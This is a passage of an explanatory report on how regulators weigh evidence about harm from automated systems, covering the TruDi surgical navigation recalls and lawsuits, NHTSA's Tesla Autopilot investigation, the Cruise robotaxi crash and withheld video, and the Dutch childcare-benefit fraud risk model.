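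The number of reports depends on three things:

reports per year = operations per year × problems per operation × share of problems that someone reports.

Judging the device's safety requires knowing the number of problems per operation. If surgeons had performed 1,000 TruDi operations a year before the change and 9,400 a year afterwards, there would have been 2.7 reports per 1,000 operations in both periods, and greater use would account for the whole ninefold rise in reports. If use had only tripled, to 3,000 operations a year, the rate would have risen to 8.3 per 1,000, about three times the earlier one. Even then, the device might be no less safe, if staff had become three times as likely to report a problem.

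A large rise in use is plausible, because the earlier period includes the product's launch. If use started at zero and grew by the same amount every year, average use in the four years after the change would be 3.3 times the average in the three years before it. That growth would leave a 2.8-fold rise unexplained. Hospitals also postponed many planned operations in 2020, which would have lowered the earlier average further.

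### What else changed

TruDi displayed wrong positions before it had any machine learning. In March 2019 Acclarent recalled suction instruments whose calibration made the system show the tip at the wrong angle, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020). Acclarent (2020) warned in a leaflet that inaccurate navigation could injure the eye sockets or the central nervous system.

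A much larger recall began on 12 November 2021, a few weeks after the company publicised the machine learning. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) covers 1,543 wrongly calibrated suction instruments and lists carotid artery damage and cerebrospinal fluid leaks among the possible results. People later reported the same kinds of injury and, in two lawsuits, blamed them on AI. Comparing the periods before and after the AI launch therefore also means comparing the periods before and after this recall. The recall may also have led hospitals to report faults they would previously have ignored.

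The operations changed too. The original system was only for sinus procedures, but the January 2020 clearance extended TruDi to surgery at the base of the skull, where a small error can do more damage. Surgeons may have taken a year or two to start using it there, so more of these operations probably fell in the later period. Version 3 also supported more instruments and had a redesigned hub for connecting them, and any of these new parts could have caused faults.

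Some of the injuries are known complications of sinus surgery. ENTtoday's *What Are Common Balloon Sinuplasty Complications* summarises a study of 208 reports about balloon sinuplasty, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. The reports date from 2008 to the start of 2019. Nearly half of the 211 events in them were complications in patients, and cerebrospinal fluid leaks were among the most common.

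Publicity can also increase reporting. The law firm Morgan & Morgan's *Dangerous Medical Device Recall* invites TruDi patients who had adverse effects to contact it. That page refers to October 2025, and Reuters' count ended in November 2025, so neither the advertisement nor the Reuters investigation can explain much of the rise. Both will make reports from 2026 onwards harder to compare with earlier ones.

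### Why the FDA's database cannot establish cause

The FDA collects reports about devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must file a report when they learn that their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that could plausibly cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. This system is called *passive reporting* because the FDA waits for reports instead of following a known group of patients.

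A manufacturer must report anything its device may have caused, so a report is not an admission of fault. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that it removes trade secrets from them, and that several may describe the same incident. Nobody knows what share of problems go unreported. MAUDE also has no figures on how much devices are used, so it cannot provide a rate. Even statistical tests that check for a rise as each report arrives need some estimate of use.

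AI adds another difficulty, because the person who files the report often cannot tell which part of the device failed. A surgeon sees only that the icon is in the wrong place. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8 per cent, mention software, algorithms or programming. The true share of software faults could be higher, since staff may have described some only as inaccurate readings, or lower, since some staff may have wrongly blamed the software.

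An investigation can greatly change the number of failures attributed to a device. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them all and concluded that its device had missed only one episode, and that some of the others were problems with displaying the data. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

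### The data that would separate the explanations

Some of the missing information probably exists in hospitals' records or on the machines themselves. The table shows what each kind would add.

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| Operations performed each month | Shows whether reports rose faster than use |
| Software version in each operation | Shows whether problems began with the 2021 release or with another one |
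| Whether the machine-learning function was on | Allows a comparison of operations with and without it on the same version |
| Type and batch of the instrument | Reveals calibration faults, which should cluster in certain batches |
| Device logs and scans taken after the operation | Show how far the displayed position was from the true one |

Operation counts are the easiest data to get and would probably resolve the most uncertainty. If the number of reports per 1,000 operations had stayed level, there would be little reason to suspect the function. If the rate had risen, the software versions would show when the rise began. A rise starting in January 2020, for example, would fit the move to skull-base surgery.

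Comparing injury rates in operations with and without path planning can be confounded, because surgeons may use it mainly for difficult anatomy, where injuries are more likely anyway. Comparing only operations of similar difficulty would be fairer. Investigators could also rerun the function on stored scans and have specialists check the anatomy it labels and the paths it draws. This would show whether it makes dangerous mistakes without waiting for more injuries.

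The logs could be decisive in investigating a single injury. If TruDi recorded the position it displayed, investigators could compare that position with the site of the damage on a later scan. If the icon was several millimetres away from the artery at the moment of injury, that would suggest the system had shown the surgeon the wrong position, whereas an icon right beside the artery would suggest that the danger had been visible on the screen.

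### The two lawsuits in Texas

Both people who had strokes have sued. Erin Ralph had a balloon sinuplasty in Fort Worth in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, that a carotid artery was damaged and that a blood clot led to her stroke. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon, by his own records, did not know he was near the artery.

Donna Fernihough had the same type of operation in May 2023 and had a stroke that day. She alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", and that the company lowered its safety standards and aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology. Even if this is true, the figure is hard to interpret because it may refer to labelling anatomy, whereas the 2 mm specification is for the instrument's position. The danger would also depend on whether the errors were near an artery.

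The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence about TruDi than two unrelated cases would be. They may have involved the same machine or the same setup method. A surgeon who uses a system often will also see more of its rare accidents, even if nothing is wrong with his technique. The surgeon in these two cases was a consultant to Acclarent from 2014 and received more than $550,000 from the company through 2024. Fernihough alleges that the surgeon warned Acclarent about unresolved problems before the launch, but Reuters could not establish whether he did.

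Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra is right about what the reports show, but they also can't rule out a causal connection. Integra's denial would be more convincing if it included operation counts and logs.

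Those records may be spread over several companies. Acclarent says in court that it only distributed TruDi. The 2020 clearance lists Acclarent as the distributor and Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the manufacturer. An operator that wanted to investigate or change the software might need help from a company that no longer owns the product.

Both suits were still in progress in February 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026), a June entry on the Fernihough case, lists no ruling or settlement. The logs could help a court, but the system's role in a single stroke would probably not rate above "possible" on the drug-safety scale used for individual cases, since surgery near an artery is risky with any equipment.

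### The curette recall of 2023

The clearest evidence that software could make TruDi show a wrong position comes from a recall with no proven link to any injury. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a fault in which the system, when running software version 2.3.1, displayed the tip of the TruDi curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. On 21 September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the affected systems until they had installed version 2.3.2. The recall covered 141 units.

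The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. The fault affected one type of instrument, which suggests the problem was in how the software handled that instrument. If the software had mislabelled the anatomy, the error should have appeared with every instrument. The recall shows that a software change can cause a dangerous error in TruDi, but it is not evidence against the machine-learning function. The fault probably does not explain the two strokes, because both happened during balloon procedures.

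The recall temporarily restricted one instrument and repaired the software, and customers did not have to send anything back. Acclarent could justify it without an injured patient because anyone could confirm by measuring that the instrument's tip was not where the system displayed it.

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is, not by how strong the proof of past harm is. Class I covers products with a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Class I recalls DeRoyal procedure packs with NormoFlo irrigation warming set* gives the example of a catheter that could break inside a blood vessel, with nine reported serious injuries. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or have a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III covers products unlikely to cause harm. The TruDi recalls of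 2019, 2021 and 2023 were all Class II, even though the 2021 notice mentioned the carotid artery.

Companies start most recalls, and the FDA classifies them afterwards. The FDA can order a recall but seldom does. RegDataLab's *Z-0127-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2023) lists the curette recall as voluntary and "Firm initiated". So the first decision about the threshold usually belongs to a company that will pay for the repair and may face lawsuits over the fault. The public may also learn of a recall late. The FDA posted the curette recall within a month, but the suction-instrument recall of March 2019 has a report date of January 2020.

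The FDA may also find it harder to investigate AI faults itself. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its device units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesperson said the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

### Recalls of AI devices in general

Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale matched FDA-authorised AI devices with the agency's recalls in a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices. About 43 per cent of the recalls (78) came within a year of authorisation. According to Reuters, this was about twice the rate for all devices that the FDA had authorised under similar rules. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* quotes the researchers' concern that the FDA's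 process "may overlook early performance failures of AI technologies".

Most AI medical devices reach the market without tests on patients, because the manufacturer only has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared version 3 of TruDi on bench tests alone.

But a recall of an AI device need not involve its AI, and the curette recall did not. Software faults are also cheap to correct, so a company may recall software for a defect that it would have tolerated in hardware. The time from authorisation to recall also depends on which authorisation one counts from. The curette recall came two months after the FDA cleared version 3, but the FDA filed the recall under the January 2020 clearance, more than three and a half years earlier.

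Studies of this kind also depend on knowing which devices contain AI. The FDA compiled its list of such devices by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms, and says the list is incomplete. The clearance summary for version 3 of TruDi lists improvements to path display and to editing the labelled anatomy but does not mention machine learning, so a search of that document would have missed the device.

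### Rolling back or switching off the function

A manufacturer usually needs a new clearance before it makes a software change that could significantly affect safety. The FDA took 28 days to clear version 3 of TruDi, according to 510k Database's *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* (2026). A manufacturer can avoid some of these delays with a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the FDA approves certain future changes and the tests they must pass in advance.

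Such a plan could provide for rollback. For TruDi, it might require the manufacturer to test every supported instrument after each update and to restore the last version that passed if any displayed position is off by more than 2 mm. It would also have to specify who reinstalls the software in each hospital and which instruments the older version can track. The FDA authorised no such plan for version 3 of TruDi, but in February it authorised one for a heart navigation system from Biosense Webster (FDA, 2026).

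Going back to the software of early 2021 without a plan would be a poor way to remove the machine learning, because hospitals would lose later repairs and support for newer instruments, which could cause new errors. If the software allows it, switching off only the machine-learning function would be a better first step, because surgeons could plan their own routes, as they did before 2021.

A rough calculation suggests that the threshold for doing so is low. If the function caused the whole rise in reported injuries, it accounted for about 2.2 a year (2.5 minus 0.33). Suppose a harmless version would prevent 0.2 injuries a year by helping surgeons plan. The break-even probability that the function caused the rise is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 2.2), or about 0.08. The figure of 0.2 is a guess, and the function's real benefit could be larger, but the clearance of version 3 included no clinical evidence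 that it helps patients.

Withdrawing the whole system would be much harder to justify, because many surgeons would have to use a rival system or none. If TruDi's tracking prevents more than 2.2 injuries a year compared with those alternatives, withdrawal would do more harm than good even if the machine-learning function caused all the extra injuries. So far, the FDA has taken neither step, and no TruDi recall has listed that function as a cause.

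## Tesla Autopilot and Cruise after crashes

Cars record much more about an accident than anyone has published about the operations that used TruDi. A recent Tesla can supply video, braking and steering data, and a log of whether its driver assistance was on. Even so, the US regulator for vehicle safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Tesla's Autopilot for 28 months before the company filed a recall. California suspended the driverless taxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, 22 days after a single crash.

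### The unreasonable-risk standard

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety-related defect. The Act defines safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and of death or injury when accidents happen. Like the FDA's recall classes, this standard is based on danger. It applies to the risk across all vehicles of a type, so NHTSA does not have to prove that the defect caused any particular crash. NHTSA can use both crashes and engineering tests as evidence of the risk.

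In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could show a defect by pointing to a significant number of failures, without identifying their engineering cause. General Motors blamed owners for overloading their trucks, but the court decided that failures from foreseeable misuse also count.

The court set no fixed number of failures, and NHTSA weighs how often a failure occurs against how severe it is. For example, it closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that moves the car by remote control, citing "low incident occurrence and low incident severity", according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*. By then, Tesla had released six software updates to address blocked cameras.

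### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane, and the driver must supervise it constantly. In 2016 a Tesla drove under a lorry that was crossing its path in Florida, killing the driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case without seeking a recall, although it criticised the way Tesla marketed Autopilot (AgriNews, 2023). Other Teslas later hit emergency vehicles parked on highways, and NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021. In June 2022 it moved to a fuller engineering analysis, partly to find out whether Autopilot weakened the driver's supervision (NHTSA, *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*).

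Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The table gives the counts from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
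| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Tesla's separate Full Self-Driving Beta system was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three groups and set aside the other 489, which included 16 of the 29 fatal ones. Counting every alleged Autopilot death would have more than doubled the death toll. The evidence was also better for the 446 crashes up to August 2022, for which investigators used detailed assessments of video and vehicle data. For the 510 later crashes, they relied mainly on descriptions that Tesla must submit under an NHTSA order.

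In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 150 metres in 5 seconds. Yet in the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a turning lorry that an attentive driver could have seen in time.

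These figures show that many drivers were not watching the road, but the data include no comparison group. Drivers without Autopilot also look away from the road and hit things that had been in view for several seconds. To show that Autopilot made such crashes more common, investigators would have needed crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads with and without it.

NHTSA acknowledged that it lacked a reliable crash rate. Tesla mostly receives data only when a crash sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Even severe crashes can go unrecorded if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. But most rival manufacturers relied on customers to report crashes, so a simple count could make Tesla look worse than companies that knew less about their own cars' crashes.

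NHTSA therefore compared designs as well as crashes. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver's attention with a system that took over much of the driving and was easy to switch on. Autopilot resisted when the driver tried to steer, then switched off its own steering. The rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. This comparison supports the finding of a defect even without a crash rate, because it shows that a safer design was feasible.

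### The driver's share of the cause

A driver who ignores a lorry for 10 seconds has contributed to the crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, acknowledged that "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role" in at least 13 fatal crashes, but it treated the misuse as a result of Autopilot's design. Autopilot drove well enough to make people trust it, and its warnings did too little to keep them alert. Some drivers crashed even though they had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

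So the crash could have two causes, both necessary. It might not have happened if the driver had been watching, or if the car had made the driver watch. An operator choosing a corrective action needs to know how many crashes a change to the system would prevent, given how people actually drive, and doesn't need to divide the blame between the two causes.

Courts have to divide the blame because they decide who pays. In August 2025 a Miami jury held a driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a 2019 crash. The driver was using Autopilot when he reached for his dropped phone and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman who was standing beside it. Tesla said it would appeal. Although the jury gave Tesla the smaller share of the blame, better monitoring might have prevented the crash.

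Driver error can also be a reason to take no action. On 4 December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas that had allegedly accelerated by themselves. It found no support for the petitioner's electrical-fault theory and concluded that drivers had probably made mistakes such as pressing the wrong pedal, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. This differs from the Autopilot case, where the defect was that the system made a particular driver error more likely.

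The two are not always easy to tell apart, because a car's pedal layout can also encourage mistakes. Teslarati reports that in March NHTSA had rejected a related petition about electric cars that slow down when the driver lifts off the accelerator, partly because many manufacturers use this design. A common design is easier for a manufacturer to defend than an unusual one, even if it causes some errors.

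### A recall that Tesla disputed

On 16 October 2023, NHTSA began a series of meetings with Tesla to present its concerns. On 12 December, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla said in the notice that it disagreed with the agency's findings, but it agreed to add warnings and alerts (Electrek (2024)). It also conceded in the notice that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

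Tesla had good reason to file the recall even if it thought NHTSA was wrong. It could send the update over the internet, and drivers would lose little more than some convenience. If the company fought the case, it risked a formal order and more bad publicity. Because an unnecessary recall would do so little harm, the break-even probability, above which a recall was the better choice, was low.

The same reasoning explains why cheap remedies are easy to agree on and may not do much. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy's five parts:

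- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, so that a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off cruise control and notices the car slowing down
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other controls off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger, higher warnings on the screen of two models

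None of these changes stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. NHTSA had found that the checks were too weak for a system that was so capable and easy to start, and the update mainly addressed the checks.

### The inquiry into the update

NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall update worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, of which 9 were frontal, 6 happened on slippery roads and 5 followed accidental overrides. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

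The 20 crashes do not show whether the update worked. In the year or so to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types. At that rate, there would have been about 80 in the 135 days between the recall and the new inquiry. The drop to 20 could mean that the update helped, but the count was preliminary, many cars received the update well after 12 December, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot.

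The agency had better evidence from its own tests. When its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Fortune (2024) reported more broadly that the agency could find no difference between the old and new warnings, but the warnings might have differed with the camera uncovered. The engineers also found that drivers could turn the single-pull option on or off, even while driving. On cars already on the road, it was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu.

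Tesla had meanwhile released other updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on slippery roads. These updates may have made the cars safer, but they make it harder to tell what the recall achieved. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left them out of the recall.

Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled vehicles, or 98.8 per cent, by late January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Reaching the cars is the main difficulty in most recalls, but this figure does not show whether the update changed how people drive. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

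The agency has partly shifted its attention to Full Self-Driving, which it is investigating separately over crashes in glare, fog and dust. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the agency moved this inquiry to an engineering analysis in 2026, after looking at nine crashes. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

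### How to test a remedy

The data NHTSA requested from Tesla would support a fair test. The agency asked for weekly miles driven with Autopilot and the remedy, with Autopilot but no remedy, and without Autopilot, and for the date each car installed the update. Crashes per mile would still depend on where people drive, so investigators should compare miles driven on the same type of road and with the same surface conditions, such as wet highways.

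The gradual release of the update could help, because in any given week some cars had it and others did not, while both faced the same weather and traffic. But according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, the first cars to receive the update had an in-cabin camera and newer hardware, so the two groups initially differed. It would be better to compare cars with the same hardware that happened to install the update in different weeks. Tesla could have improved this comparison further by randomizing the order in which cars received the update.

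A test also needs enough time. If the remedy reduced the three types of crash by 30 per cent, investigators would need about 150 crashes before the update and 105 over the same number of miles after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction at the usual level of statistical significance. At 216 crashes a year, that would take about eight months on each side of the update. For fatal frontal crashes alone, of which there were four in the later year of data, it would take nearly 40 years. The inquiry therefore opened too early to measure the effect on crashes, but investigators could already check whether the warnings had changed.

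Drivers can switch off part of the remedy, which also makes its effect harder to measure. Those who choose the single-pull option are probably more careful than average, so they would have fewer crashes even if it did nothing. Investigators should therefore compare all cars that received the update with all cars that had not, whatever setting their drivers chose. Medical researchers do the same in drug trials when some patients stop taking the drug. The result then includes the effect of drivers ignoring the option. If 10 per cent of drivers use it and it prevents half of their accidental-override crashes, the total number of such crashes falls by only 5 per cent.

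Counting warnings or suspensions would produce results sooner, but those figures depend on the software's settings. NHTSA noted that Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the checks made just after Autopilot starts. Fewer warnings could mean more attentive drivers or a less sensitive system. Investigators also need to count crashes in Full Self-Driving, because suspended or annoyed drivers may switch to it and crash while using it.

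Testing a remedy is simpler for a fully driverless car. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said that all its cars had it. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. No human driver could have contributed to the violations, and each is visible on video, so a handful after the fix is enough to show that it was incomplete. The lack of citations since March is weaker evidence, because police and schools do not see every stop.

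### One crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over, as it would after a minor bump, and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

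The first impact had a human cause and might have happened whatever car was in the next lane. But an attentive human driver would have realised that someone might be under the car and stayed still, rather than dragging her. There was no real doubt about which system had caused the dragging, although nobody could say precisely how much it added to her injuries.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver, and the state's Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers in them. This ended the company's service in the state, but it was a restriction because Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country.

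Two weeks after the suspension, Cruise filed a recall of 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay stationary after a similar collision. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles by then, so by its estimate the chance of at least one such crash was between 5 and 39 per cent. A regulator can infer very little about the rate from one event over that distance.

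### The missing part of the video

The DMV argued mainly that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed it at a meeting on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting.

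Cruise said at first that it had shown regulators the complete video. In January 2024, a law firm it had hired to investigate reported that staff had intended to play the whole video in meetings with regulators, but a poor internet connection had interfered. Staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

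Withholding a video does not make a car's software any more dangerous. But a regulator relies on the operator for most of what it knows about the system, so concealment changes what the rest of the evidence is worth. Suppose the DMV thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Cruise was hiding serious problems. Suppose also that a company of that kind would leave out the dragging half the time, and an honest one only 5 per cent of the time, by accident. After the omission, the probability that Cruise was hiding problems rises to

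(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.53.

The numbers are invented, but they show how one omission can change a decision without any new evidence about the cars. The omission also makes milder actions less attractive, because a regulator can leave a system running and watch it closely only if it trusts the operator to report what happens. The software recall fixed the fault in the cars but could not restore that trust, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed and growing competition.

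Regulators can be misled if they treat an operator's candour as a measure of safety, because a frank company may still have dangerous cars. Tesla openly disputed NHTSA's conclusions, which is different from hiding evidence and should not by itself lower the threshold for intervening.

### Two thresholds

NHTSA had evidence of a recurring pattern across hundreds of Autopilot crashes, but only weak evidence of what any single driver would have done without the system. It used this evidence to obtain a mild change to 2 million cars. The DMV severely restricted a few hundred Cruise cars after one crash with a clear mechanism, although it had almost no evidence of how often such a crash would recur.

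Cruise faced the more severe action on weaker evidence, which seems backwards because severe actions usually call for stronger evidence. This was partly because the public lost little when Cruise stopped, since San Francisco still had taxis, buses and human-driven ride services. The law also differed for the two companies. Cruise needed a state permit that the DMV could withdraw at once, while Tesla needed no such permit for Autopilot, so NHTSA had to build a case that could withstand a court challenge. Because the evidence about Cruise's cars was so thin, the low threshold is easier to defend for a temporary measure than for a permanent one.

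NHTSA probably waited for more evidence than such a mild remedy required. It could have sought better warnings once it had seen enough frontal crashes to recognize the pattern, then used the full analysis of 956 crashes to decide whether stronger limits were necessary. Four of the 13 fatal frontal crashes happened in the last year of the data, after the engineering analysis had begun, though nobody knows whether the update would have prevented any of them.

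### Whether suspension costs lives

The strongest objection to both actions is that a system can cause some crashes and still prevent more. If robotaxis kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, suspending them makes deaths more likely by shifting miles to human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued that waiting for driverless cars to be nearly perfect, rather than allowing them once they are slightly better than human drivers, could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over several decades.

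The premise has some support for driverless cars. Waymo said in 2025 that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)). This is the company's own claim and covers only its own cars. Cruise had compared its first million driverless miles with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and reported that its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions. Most collisions at city speeds are minor, so this is weak evidence about deaths.

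A fleet has to drive a very long distance before its record can show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. The US had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. If a fleet were exactly as deadly, the chance of no deaths in *n* million miles would be *e*^(−0.0126*n*). This falls below 5 per cent only after about 240 million miles, nearly 50 times as far as Cruise's cars had driven. The national average also includes roads that are unlike city streets.

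The same rate limits the immediate harm from suspending Cruise. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.06 deaths over 5 million miles, so even if Cruise's cars never killed anyone, keeping them off the road for another 5 million miles would lead to about 0.06 more deaths. Delaying a technology that might later cover billions of miles would do more harm if the technology works. How much more depends on what rivals do, and a second badly handled crash could also have delayed the technology.

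The objection matters more for Autopilot because the distances driven are larger, but there is less evidence for the premise. Tesla has long published figures that show fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot, but they mainly count crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. The definition of a crash can greatly change the comparison. If, for example, all drivers together have one police-reported crash per 700,000 miles, and 18 per cent of these involve an airbag, they have one airbag crash per 3.9 million miles. A system with one airbag crash per 5 million miles looks seven times safer when compared with the rate for all police-reported crashes, but only about 1.3 times safer when compared with the rate for airbag crashes. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers,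 reported little evidence that partial automation of this kind prevents crashes.

Suppose Autopilot is nonetheless safer on average than driving without it. Over some distance, say it prevents 30 crashes by keeping tired drivers in their lanes and causes 10 by letting others stop paying attention. Withdrawing it would then lead to a net increase of 20 crashes. But a better attention check that prevented 8 of the 10 without discouraging anyone from using the system would make it safer still. Autopilot's average safety would therefore be a strong reason not to withdraw it, but hardly a reason not to repair it. Tesla could have been right about that average and still have owed its customers a remedy that worked.

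## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands and Sweden

The car and its driver can both contribute to an Autopilot crash. Responsibility can be divided further when a welfare office uses a model to choose which claims to check for errors or fraud. The model only selects the claim. An official then asks for documents and may stop the payment, and the law determines how much the claimant must repay.

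The Dutch tax authority and the Swedish Social Insurance Agency both introduced welfare fraud scoring models in 2013 and have since stopped using them, though not because anyone had shown that the models had hurt people.

### How the Dutch model chose claims

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the state later reclaims any overpayment. From April 2013 to November 2019 the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, ran a risk model before each month's payments of childcare and housing benefit. The model scored each pending claim from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, the average score was 0.05 and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

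The score combined several dozen indicators, weighted using past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. For childcare benefit, the indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the claimant had a partner, and the distance from home to the childcare. The year-by-year list *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen* also includes house moves and the number of people registered at the address. Another indicator was Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score.

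A high score delayed payment but did not determine whether someone was entitled to benefit. New claimants sometimes waited a few months. Existing claimants kept receiving their old amount while they waited for any increase. The official who checked the claim saw neither the score nor the reasons for it.

The office stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Its management formally ended the model's use in July 2020, on the grounds that the office had not met the requirement in European data protection law to describe the privacy risks properly.

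That same month the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which concluded that the citizenship indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory. The authority could see the indicator in the model's scorecards. It did not have to show that anyone had lost money, because unequal treatment without good justification is a harm in itself.

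The data protection authority had received its first tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told it that nationality played no part in selecting claimants for extra checks. The director of the benefits office did not correct this until April 2019. The office had already removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

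### The score, the law and the officials

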